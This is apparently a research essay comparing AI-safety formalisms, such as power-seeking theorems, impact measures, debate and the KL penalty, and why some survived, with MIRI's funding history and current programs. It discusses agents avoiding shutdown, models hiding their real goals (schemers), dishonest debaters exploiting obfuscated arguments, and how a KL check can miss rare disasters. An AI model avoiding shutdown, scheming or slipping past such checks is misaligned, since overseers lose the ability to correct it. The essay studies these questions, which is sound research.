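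Suppose an agent can either shut down or move to one of those nine states. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it picks the best of the ten options. Each is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is optimal for 10% of reward functions. The theorems generalize this argument to cases where the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of matching states produces a reward function that favours the larger set. For most reward functions, it is therefore optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

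The paper made no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and left the step from optimal policies to trained ones for future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, attempted part of that step. It showed that agents tend to seek power even if they aren't optimal, as long as someone can redirect their decisions towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as their utility function. The result even covers quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution.

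Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raised five challenges to using such theorems as evidence of existential risk. The example shows one gap, since avoiding shutdown because there are nine other places to go falls far short of disempowering humanity.

### Turner's doubts

Turner also came to doubt how people used the theorems. Writing on his website, turntrout, about the sequel, he called the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment. He also said the 2019 paper treated reward as something a trained system tries to maximize. In common training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the model, so a trained system may earn a lot of reward without having reward as its goal.

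Turner (2024) went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, arguing against inferring that training will probably produce a schemer, a model that hides its real goals, just because there are more possible schemers than honest models. Turner compared this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers on other inputs, yet training found one that generalized. Turner listed both papers on power as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours" on such theorems.

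The theorems remain valid despite this criticism. They count reward functions, and nobody has shown that training produces goals in proportion to that count. They still apply to a system that chooses actions by their expected results. The memo also made an exception for systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. That exception matters more now that developers train language models to carry out long tasks, although the theorems alone can't establish what goals such models acquire.

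### Why work on impact measures slowed

The main methods for measuring impact appeared between 2018 and 2020. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviews problems such as the choice of baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023), also a review, still presents the 2019 version of AUP. These reviews suggest that new methods became rarer after 2020.

The researchers had seen some of the reasons early. Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states needs a million values, and the exact computation is impossible for SafeLife. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna asked how to define inaction outside toy environments, and whether agents could simply learn from human feedback to avoid side effects. Krakovna and colleagues had expected a built-in penalty to be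 more reliable than feedback, but developers of language models later relied heavily on feedback.

Turner gave different reasons on AXRP in 2021. He expected people to adjust the penalty's strength too far. AUP also didn't address inner alignment, the question of whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. The work on power had also made him doubt that maximizing an objective, with or without a penalty, was the right way to get safe behaviour.

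Side effects are now a practical concern for language models too, because agents built on them edit files and use software. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's penalty to such agents, replacing the auxiliary Q-values with scores from weaker models. They identified three faults in the original: it needs optimal Q-values, gives no principled way to set λ, and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often harm occurs. Their version still compares actions with a cautious default, so it applies AUP's central idea in a new setting, but one paper isn't enough to show that the approach has revived.

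## Which traits separate the survivors

Any explanation of why some formalisms last has to fit both impact measures and debate. Impact measures addressed a single problem and reduced side effects in simulations, yet most researchers stopped developing them. Debate was far more ambitious and had to be revised several times, but Google DeepMind was still testing it in training in 2026.

Four traits look like good candidates. Applying them requires definitions exact enough for people to dispute the answers.

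- A formalism is either a design proposal for building systems or a descriptive tool for analysing them.
- It counts as tested if someone ran an experiment that could have counted against its core claim, and as tested in part if the experiments covered only a simplified version or a single assumption.
- Its scope is broad if its founders wanted to solve a general problem, such as how to trust a more capable system. Its scope is narrow if it measures, explains or limits one kind of failure.
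- It is close to training if its founding work describes a neural network in training, at a medium distance if it describes machine-learning systems in general, and far if it describes an ideal reasoner or no learning system at all.

| Formalism | Kind | Tested | Scope | Closeness to training | What has survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagrams | Descriptive tool | Yes | Narrow | Medium | Name, idea, and guarantee if the diagram is right |
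| Overoptimization curves | Descriptive tool | Yes | Narrow | Close | Name and idea |
| KL penalty | Design proposal | Yes | Narrow | Close | Name and idea |
| Debate | Design proposal | In part | Broad | Medium | Name and idea |
| Four kinds of Goodhart's law | Descriptive tool | No | Narrow | Far | Name and idea |
| Unhackable rewards | Descriptive tool | No | Narrow | Medium | Name, idea, and guarantee as a warning |
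| Quantilizers | Design proposal | In part | Narrow | Far | Name, idea, and guarantee in best-of-n |
| Logical induction | Neither | No | Broad | Far | Name, idea, and guarantee in theory only |
| Assistance games | Design proposal | Yes | Broad | Far | Name, and idea in research |
| Impact measures | Design proposal | Yes | Narrow | Medium | Name, and traces of the idea |
| Power-seeking theorems | Descriptive tool | No | Narrow | Far | Name, with the idea in dispute |
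| Proof-based tiling | Design proposal | No | Broad | Far | Name |

Causal influence diagrams, the curves, the KL penalty and debate meet the earlier standard, which requires outside use and either a changed decision or a passed test. Debate meets it through its idea, not its theorems. Impact measures, the power-seeking theorems and proof-based tiling have faded or lost their main defenders. The other five are in between.

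Several entries are debatable. Logical induction is a standard for reasoning, so it fits neither kind. Demski would object to calling tiling a design proposal. The power-seeking theorems concern policies and rewards, which might justify "medium". The outcomes can also change, since Shallow Review's *Theory*, an index of theoretical AI safety research, still lists four papers on tiling agents. These are all prominent cases, so it means little that their names survived.

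### Four traits and their hardest cases

Two of the five descriptive tools have clearly held up, as have two of the six design proposals, so being descriptive doesn't separate the survivors. Descriptive tools also face an easier standard, because a researcher can diagram an existing training method, while a developer who adopts a new design has to change the method. The power-seeking theorems were just as easy to use, but Turner came to regret how people used them.

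Experiments look more important, because all four survivors had at least partial tests and none of the five untested formalisms has clearly held up. But passing a test is one way to meet the standard for holding up, so some of this association is automatic. Causation can also run the other way, because researchers prefer to test ideas they already find promising.

Impact measures are the hardest case for the idea that good test results help a theory survive. They succeeded in tests, but only in games and grid worlds, where an experimenter can say exactly what would happen if the agent did nothing. Developers then turned to language models, for which that baseline is much harder to define. Good test results apparently help most when the tested systems resemble the ones developers build later, which is difficult to know in advance. Logical induction achieved one kind of success without experiments,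 because mathematicians can check its proofs.

Narrow scope helps a formalism last only a little, if at all. Three of the eight narrow formalisms have clearly held up, compared with one of the four broad ones, and reclassifying a single case could remove the difference. The broad survivor is debate, which lasted partly because people could change or use one piece at a time. Theorists could repair the theorem and keep the game, while experimenters could use a single critic and leave out the recursion. Proof-based tiling had no such smaller version, because an agent that can't justify trusting its successor gains little from the rest of the argument. But this flexibility isn't enough for a formalism to last, since an impact penalty is also easy to use separately and hasn't clearly held up.

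The survivors differ most clearly from the rest in how close they are to training. Both of the close formalisms have held up, compared with two of the four at a medium distance and none of the six that are far away. However, one of the two close ones is the KL penalty, which spread with little help from theory. The theorems about heavy tails and imperfect imitators came later and mostly exposed its weaknesses. Its success shows that developers keep a practice that works, but it is weaker evidence that they keep a theory because it describes training.

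### What a training run records

A narrower hypothesis is that a formalism lasts if developers can estimate its quantities from an ordinary training run. Such a run produces answers, their probabilities under the trained and reference policies, and their proxy rewards. Developers can use these to estimate KL divergence, but not an assistance game's prior over human goals or a state's power averaged over all reward functions. Attainable utility preservation requires extra value estimates for its auxiliary rewards.

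The hypothesis fits those cases but not causal influence diagrams, because training logs do not contain the diagrams' arrows. It only partly fits the overoptimization curves, because a run records the KL divergence but not the gold reward.

The hypothesis is better at explaining which part of a formalism people use. Meta's win rate and DeepSeek's number of training steps are easy to observe, unlike α and β. Debate experiments likewise relied on a judge's verdicts rather than the stability or sensitivity of the arguments. Comparing parts of the same formalism is more informative than comparing different formalisms because the original idea and its founders stay the same.

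A quantity that is easy to measure may be a poor safeguard. Suppose training makes a disaster 10,000 times as likely, from one in a billion answers to one in 100,000. This adds less than 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence, and a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of including the disaster. A developer could estimate the KL divergence accurately and still miss the change. They would see it if they knew the largest factor by which any answer's probability had risen, which a quantilizer caps, but they can't establish that maximum from a sample.

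Best-of-n avoids this difficulty because its cap follows from n, which the developer chooses. Likewise, developers know some of the arrows in a causal influence diagram from their own design choices. Both guarantees survive because their main assumptions are facts about how people built the system.

### Does intelligence have simple laws?

The gap between ideal agents and real training also raises the broader question of whether intelligence has laws simple enough for a useful theory. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about this dispute, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to Richard Ngo in September 2018 and says the participants also disagree about what the dispute is.

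Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation, with evolutionary fitness, which depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its environment. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and doubted that a simple theory could describe it. Ngo later added that some concepts stop making sense at the extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but there is no such thing as perfect fitness, and perfect rationality might be just as meaningless.

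One defender of MIRI's research accepted the comparison with fitness but replied that biologists still need the theory of evolution. This person also saw logical induction as a move away from perfect rationality, because it describes how a reasoner with limited resources improves. Another participant pointed to cryptography, where engineers can use theory to learn which guarantees they can hope for, even though the theory relies on unproved conjectures. They would have little chance of finding rare security failures by trial and error.

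A critic then restated the disagreement in terms of layers. Adding two numbers in Python almost always works, so programmers can ignore the machine code underneath and build many layers on top. An imprecise theory can support conclusions about what it directly describes, but the errors grow as people build further layers on those conclusions. The critic thought MIRI's theories would remain imprecise and were at least two layers from an advanced AI system, since they would have to change machine learning before they could affect one.

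The record mostly fits this argument. The curves describe training directly, while logical induction and tiling are several steps away from it. Debate instead supports the comparison with cryptography, because theorists weakened its assumption of unlimited computing power and still proved something useful. So the test of an idealized model is whether anyone can make its assumptions more realistic without losing the result.

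Ngo now accepts something close to the view that the 2018 essay criticized. When a commenter on *What just happened?* said that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, the post's writer replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. This is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The writer also acknowledged that looking for simple theories hadn't worked in every field.

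### Concepts as the measure of success

MIRI's aim of "deconfusion" suggests another standard. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Nate Soares, 2018) defines the term as making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is the question of what happens when we subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". Even the best mathematicians had no coherent answer in 1700, but later mathematicians worked out concepts that let a student answer it today.

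*Embedded Agency* looks for similar confusions in the theory of agents. The usual theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who affects the game from outside. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and this can break a standard definition. If the agent already knows that it won't take action A, then A has probability zero. The probability of an outcome B if it takes A is then

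$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

so the agent can't use this formula to compare A with what it will actually do. Demski and Garrabrant weren't predicting that AI systems would fail in this way. They worried that developers would build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts. They presented their questions as an intellectual puzzle, and compared the difference between their work and more applied alignment research to the difference between science and engineering.

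This suggests judging idealized models by the concepts they leave behind. MIRI has some evidence in its favor by that standard. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally said that many of the ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency". MIRI's review of its work in 2018 lists the paper on the four kinds of Goodhart's law, which grew out of an earlier post by Garrabrant. It also lists "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper on systems that learn to pursue a different objective from the one their developers trained them on. Garrabrant wrote it with a MIRI intern and three outside collaborators.

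Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the taxonomy's four kinds, so at least one set of concepts reached experimenters. But the taxonomy consists mostly of definitions and examples, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" is also largely informal. Their influence is better evidence for careful conceptual work than for theorems about ideal agents. In a comment on *What just happened?*, an early contributor to the theory of cooperation between programs saw little connection between this kind of theory and the AI systems now under development, and valued it as enjoyable mathematics and philosophy.

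Conceptual progress is also hard to verify. Soares conceded that people would have to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. When Rob Bensinger (2018) shared the update in *On MIRI's new research directions*, one commenter argued that MIRI was causing some of its own confusion by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function, as in mathematics, and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. If the commenter was right, a group devoted to clearer concepts had missed a basic ambiguity. Separating the two senses is also an example of useful conceptual work, because an algorithm that does one need not do the other.

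Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defended doing this research without experiments. Altair argued that powerful agents don't exist yet, that current AI models don't show the behaviour in question, and that researchers lack understanding rather than data. Altair compared the research to the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without running experiments. People also invented general-purpose programming languages before they built general-purpose computers.

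An anonymous critic replied that researchers could already study people and current AI models, and that they would have little reason to trust a theory about a future system if it applied to neither. The critic also saw a selection effect, because people remember the few pieces of abstract mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. Another commenter pointed out that people forget most experiments too, and that first-principles reasoning had produced some extremely valuable ideas, such as Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", an ordered structure without a repeating pattern. The critic answered that such ideas became reliable only after scientists compared them with observations.

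Theorists can discover a good concept without an experiment, as Turing did, but they can't find out that they chose the wrong one if they never apply their theory to real systems. A reasonable compromise is to credit a concept when outsiders use it to draw a distinction that changes what they measure or build. The kinds of Goodhart's law pass this test, as Gao and colleagues' work shows, but the Löbian obstacle hasn't so far.

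### Twelve cases with known outcomes

Twelve cases are too few to establish a simple rule, though they can refute one. The traits can't fully explain the outcomes, because the four kinds of Goodhart's law and the power-seeking theorems have the same entry for every trait, yet researchers still use the four kinds, while Turner disowned the main use of the theorems.

The closest comparisons also suggest different explanations. In the table, impact measures differ from causal influence diagrams only in being design proposals, which suggests that descriptive tools last longer. But impact measures differ from the KL penalty only in being further from training, which suggests that closeness to training matters more. Each pair also differs in ways the table leaves out, such as how soon developers could benefit.

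Closeness is the best candidate, but its pattern could also have arisen by chance. All four clear survivors are among the six formalisms at a close or medium distance. If we picked four of the twelve formalisms at random, all four would come from those six about 3% of the time. But if we tested five unrelated traits, each with a 3% chance of producing such a pattern, at least one would do so about 14% of the time. The result also depends on how individual formalisms are classified. If we call debate "far" because its theorem concerned ideal players, only three of the four survivors are among the five formalisms still at a close or medium distance, and a random pick of four would include at least three of those five about 15% of the time.

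Even these figures are too favourable, because the cases aren't independent. People at MIRI worked on quantilizers, tiling, logical induction and the Goodhart taxonomy. Turner helped develop both attainable utility preservation and the power-seeking theorems, and Christiano worked on both debate and the KL penalty. A shared preference for a certain kind of problem could explain several rows. The traits overlap too, since the two formalisms closest to training are also narrow and tested.

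Hindsight affects the entries as well. Debate looks closer to training now that people have trained models with it. In 2018, a sceptic might have classed it with tiling, as another theorem about reasoners that cannot exist. A fairer study would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the design ideas in Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), *AGI Safety Literature Review*. One group could classify each idea using only the original papers, and a second group could judge what became of it without seeing those classifications.

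Predictions made in advance would also help. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) is a small example. In it, Garrabrant forecast that year's progress in several areas, and later scored the published results on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Models of the world for agents within it | 3 | 1 |
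| Trusting and directing more capable successors | 2 | 1 |
| Preventing conflict between a system's parts | 2 | 2 |

Garrabrant was too optimistic in three of these four areas. However, MIRI kept more of its work private than he had expected, and it warned against treating the scores as a measure of its overall progress. He had predicted less progress in the last area than in decision theory or models of the world, yet "Risks from Learned Optimization" came from it, so even someone directing the research had trouble telling which area would produce a lasting idea.

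## Sponsorship and timing as rival explanations

A formalism may have lasted mainly because an AI company or a government employed the people who developed it, or because it appeared just as language models made it testable, whatever its merits. This explanation is plausible because most theorists couldn't have run the important experiments. Gao and colleagues needed a reward model that OpenAI had already trained, and Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini.

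The best-documented case is MIRI, because a major funder published its doubts about the research and MIRI published a reply.

### A grant despite strong reservations

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI submitted five results it considered among its best. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on reflection in a theorem prover, and the other four concerned uncertainty about mathematical facts. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight academics to review the written papers. Program officer Daniel Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

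The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the theorem-prover paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

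Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but still gave MIRI $500,000. It wasn't confident in its assessment, since few people were qualified to judge the work, and it thought other funders were unlikely to support such unusual research. It also wanted more people, with more varied approaches, to work on AI risk. It gave the money partly to recognize MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem and partly to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

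Nate Soares conceded in MIRI's reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. One adviser had argued that whether a fixed system behaves reasonably matters more than what it does in the limit. Soares called research on fixed systems a good use of effort, but he thought mainstream researchers would do it anyway. He traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He thought it would be much harder to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The second belief looks poor in hindsight, because developers built the most capable systems from neural networks, and nobody has a principled understanding of how those reason.

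The advisers weren't neutral. Two of the four, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed debate two years later, and a third, Jacob Steinhardt, had criticized the tiling work in 2013. They may have favoured research like their own. But Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers with so little time probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

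### How logical induction changed the funder's mind

The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation and reviewed the result, but no outside academic reviewed it. Soares explained that it grew out of two of the papers that had not impressed reviewers. One gave a method for respecting logical relations between claims, such as that two incompatible claims can't both be likely. The other gave a method for learning from patterns, such as the frequency of digits in π. The simplest versions of the two methods conflicted, and attempts to combine the methods led to logical induction.

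A machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding then gave logical induction a very positive review. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget, and cited the review as a major reason. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a better case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

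The larger grant followed a result that an expert admired for its quality and promise, but Open Philanthropy did not claim that anyone had used the theorem.

### From theory to unpublished engineering

MIRI's spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018. It was growing mainly to pursue research directions begun in 2017, which needed engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) describes researchers building software to test their intuitions. One aim was to replace gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, with something easier to understand and align. MIRI also continued its work on logical induction and related theory.

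MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It worried that some insights might help people build more powerful AI, and its researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to consider publication. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to get feedback, recruit people and raise money. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted it earlier, and that it had become workable partly because money was less of a constraint. He also reported solving the original version of the tiling problem, but said he wasn't spending much time writing papers.

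Better funding made it easier for MIRI to work without an outside audience. This probably made other researchers less likely to adopt its work, because they can't use a formalism that hasn't been published.

By the time of MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its annual spending had reached about $7.4 million, and it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep focusing on it. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory. One reason for stopping was that progress seemed too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

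In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and policymakers and the public had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI had hoped. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed with the change. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its theoretical experience to support regulation.

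MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which did the theoretical work, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided to part ways.

Abram Demski had been out of work for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He had not yet secured funding and invited readers to support him directly, but he mainly planned to continue the same research. He said secrecy had left him somewhat burned out. He also said research was significantly slower without public feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed.

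Money was not enough to get MIRI's formalisms into use. But MIRI neither trained large models nor belonged to a company that did, so its history doesn't refute the claim that formalisms last because their creators work at such companies.

### Where the other authors worked

The table lists where the authors worked when each formalism's first main paper appeared, and when people had applied it to language models.

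| Formalism | First main paper | Authors' workplace | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based tiling | 2013 | MIRI | None known |
| Quantilizers | 2015 | MIRI | Only through best-of-n |
| Assistance games | 2016 | Berkeley | Proposed in 2025 |
| KL penalty | 2016 | Google and universities | By 2019 |
| Logical induction | 2016 | MIRI | None known |
| Debate | 2018 | OpenAI | By 2024 |
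| Impact measures | 2018 | DeepMind | By 2026 |
| Four kinds of Goodhart's law | 2018 | MIRI and elsewhere | By 2022, to interpret the curves |
| Causal influence diagrams | 2019 | DeepMind | By 2023 |
| Power-seeking theorems | 2019 | Universities | None known |
| Unhackable rewards | 2022 | Universities | None known |
| Overoptimization curves | 2022 | OpenAI | From the start |

Five of the twelve came at least partly from an AI company. Four of those five have clearly held up, and none of the other seven has. If we picked four of the twelve at random, all four would be among those five about 1% of the time. The figure for closeness to training was 3%, so in these cases company involvement is a slightly better predictor than any of the four traits.

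A steady salary doesn't explain this pattern. If we count MIRI as a sponsor too, nine of the twelve had one, and four picked at random would all come from those nine about 25% of the time. If sponsorship matters, it is more likely because companies provide access to models, computing power and colleagues who train AI systems.

Part of the association is automatic, as it was for experiments, because researchers at a company can change a decision about training or testing much more easily than researchers elsewhere. We would also know less about a decision if the company never published its reasons.

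### Company support without success, and success without much support

Impact measures are the clearest counterexample to the sponsorship explanation. Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors worked at DeepMind when they introduced relative reachability in 2018, but penalties for side effects did not become a standard part of training despite the company's support. Assistance games also had a senior advocate. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both of the 2016 papers, later became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, yet using assistance games to train language models is still only a proposal.

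The taxonomy of four kinds of Goodhart's law spread with very little support. Although MIRI employed Garrabrant, its review of 2018 lists the paper under outreach and exposition instead of research results, and it spent far more on its private engineering project. OpenAI's researchers still used the taxonomy. Trying it took almost no effort, since they only had to read a short paper and apply its terms to curves they had already measured. A training method takes much more work to try, so sponsorship probably matters more for design proposals than for concepts.

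Geoffrey Irving kept working on debate as he changed employers. He co-wrote the 2018 proposal at OpenAI and the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate at DeepMind. According to his *Reflections on AISI*, he left DeepMind in December 2023 for the UK government's AI Security Institute and officially started there in April 2024. The safety case sketch and further theorems came after that. In 2026 he and several former members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team joined Resolution, a new nonprofit with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

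Irving's persistence may explain debate's survival better than the support of any single employer. OpenAI had the first chance to develop the idea, but much of the later theory came from places where Irving worked. His involvement can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind published its large training experiment more than two years after he left, and three outsiders found and repaired the error in the prover-estimator theorem. Tiling also had a persistent advocate in Demski, who kept working on it after he lost his salary, but it didn't attract a comparable group of experimenters.

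The overoptimization curves depended even less on their original authors. OpenAI made the first experiment possible, and later groups could repeat it with other models. John Schulman, one of those authors, had left OpenAI by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024), but researchers elsewhere were already using the experimental design and continued to extend it.

### Arriving before or after language models

OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reportedly had 100 million users within two months, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). If good timing were the main cause of success, formalisms from this period should have done best.

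Two of the four formalisms from 2019 or later have clearly held up, compared with two of the eight earlier ones, which is a weak pattern. The curves arrived at an ideal time, but so did unhackable rewards, which have had much less practical use. The KL penalty appeared three years before the GPT-2 experiments, in a project about melodies and molecules. The gap was even longer for debate. Barnes and Christiano still used people as debaters in 2020, and the reinforcement-learning experiments with language models came in 2026.

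The publication date therefore seems to matter less than whether researchers could apply the idea once language models were available. A KL penalty needs only probabilities that a language model already produces, and a debate needs only text and a judge. Impact measures had bad timing in this sense, because their baseline was hard to define for language models.

The best evidence that timing mattered is the advisers' 2016 warning, because they gave it before the outcome was known. They thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came soon through deep learning, and MIRI's leaders later ended their support for the theory partly because they thought too little time was left. Both judgements were about whether the theory could become relevant to real systems before those systems became dangerous, and neither implies that the theorems were wrong. Timing overlaps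 heavily with closeness to training, because a theory far from current methods needs more time to become useful.

### Did sponsors create the successes or choose them?

Companies may hire people whose ideas already look useful. If so, sponsorship is partly a sign of merit, and the pattern in the table exaggerates the effect of sponsorship. The same process occurred at a funder, Open Philanthropy, which made its larger grant in 2017 after a strong review of logical induction.

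The 2016 grant is more informative about what money can do because Open Philanthropy gave it while doubting the research, so it is less likely to have chosen work that would have succeeded anyway. But the $500,000 was for general support and made up a fraction of MIRI's budget, and MIRI had already reached the main result on logical induction, so we can't tell which later work the grant made possible. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among proposals it rated equally, then comparing the outcomes of those it funded with those it didn't.

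Companies also don't choose research on merit alone. Irving once thought that most of the safety research he wanted to see belonged inside AI companies, and now calls that "a bad take". He attributes the narrow range of strategies in companies to cultural preferences, some groupthink and a focus on work that depends on their special access to models. These influences would favour formalisms close to training even if more distant ones were equally promising. They would also help explain why the workplace and closeness to training predict nearly the same outcomes.

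Government support is too recent to explain most of the record. The UK institute's alignment programme, for example, had raised £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 grants. By then the KL penalty was already standard, and most of the formalisms that faded had lost momentum.

Sponsorship probably explains much of which formalisms people could test on large models and how long researchers could keep repairing them. It explains much less about the results. Dishonest debaters could still exploit obfuscated arguments despite OpenAI's support, and impact measures still lacked a workable baseline outside simple games despite DeepMind's. Timing adds little as a separate cause, except for work such as the curves, which depended on models that had only just become available. But with only one clear company-backed failure among the twelve cases, nobody can say how many of the other seven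 failures would have held up if the researchers behind them had worked at companies that had the models.

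## Current formal programs judged by the same traits

Resolution's grant of up to $160 million is more than 20 times what MIRI spent in 2020, and its researchers can leave much of the proving to AI. Today's formal programs therefore have far better funding and timing than the earlier ones did. The table classifies six programs by the four traits that might distinguish the past theories that held up from those that didn't.

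| Program | Kind | Tested | Scope | Closeness to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Descriptive tool | Yes, with mixed results | Broad | Medium |
| Heuristic arguments | Descriptive tool | In part | Broad | Far |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Design proposal | In part | Broad | Medium |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Neither | No | Broad | Far |
| Natural latents | Descriptive tool | No | Broad | Far |
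| Formal corrigibility | Design proposal | No | Narrow | Far |

None of them began as close to training as the KL penalty or the overoptimization curves did.

### Singular learning theory

Many nearby settings of a neural network's parameters usually compute the same function. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much freedom the data leave. Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v, and its loss (a measure of its error) is u² + v². Keeping the loss below ε confines the parameters to a disc of area πε. If the loss is (u + v)² instead, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, and the allowed region is a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. In general the volume shrinks roughly like

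$$\mathrm{Vol}\{\text{loss} < \varepsilon\} \;\propto\; \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip, so a lower λ means that the data pin down fewer directions.

Bayesian learning favors solutions with a lower λ when their losses are equal, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. With n data points, a solution's weight is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). Given a million data points, a solution with a λ of 10 outweighs one with a λ of 12 by a factor of about a trillion. But developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference, so the theorem doesn't directly describe that training.

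Timaeus, a nonprofit whose leaders helped found Resolution, applies the theory to alignment. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) states the programme's central hypothesis, that the loss near a trained network encodes the network's internal structure. If so, researchers could watch the geometry of the loss during training to see when a new mechanism forms. In 2025 *Embryology of a Language Model* studied a model with 3 million parameters, and within about a year researchers had applied related methods to a reward model with 9 billion.

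Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked the geometry against a mechanism they had identified by intervening on parts of a network. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, closes nested brackets in the right order, and found a five-stage mechanism. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training.

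A component's curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises around its parameters, tended to change when its causal importance did, with a median correlation of 0.51. But this was largely a trend across the whole model, so it reveals little about what any one component does. A measure closer to λ was specific to components, but it didn't track the growth of a component that had already joined the mechanism.

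The researchers also found a fault in the standard way of estimating λ, which samples parameter settings near the trained ones. With the usual options, each weight in the samples differed from its trained value by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When the researchers kept the samples close enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior.

All three researchers work at UCLA, so outsiders have now run a test that could have counted against the theory. The result was mixed, but neither logical induction nor tiling ever had such a test. The theory has not changed any decisions, such as leading a developer to alter a training run because of a measured λ.

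### Heuristic arguments and rare events

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probabilities of very rare disasters by analysing a network's weights instead of running it, because sampling usually misses such rare events. This work grew out of ARC's 2022 search for a heuristic estimator.

Suppose that a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the neuron passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Its average output is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, which can be calculated without running the network. In later layers the inputs are no longer exactly normal, so *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks a series of corrections called cumulants, which begin with the mean and covariance and go on to finer features of the distribution.

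They proved that for a random network with n neurons per layer, their best method reaches a given accuracy about n times as fast as sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a certain class of neurons and a small enough target error. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

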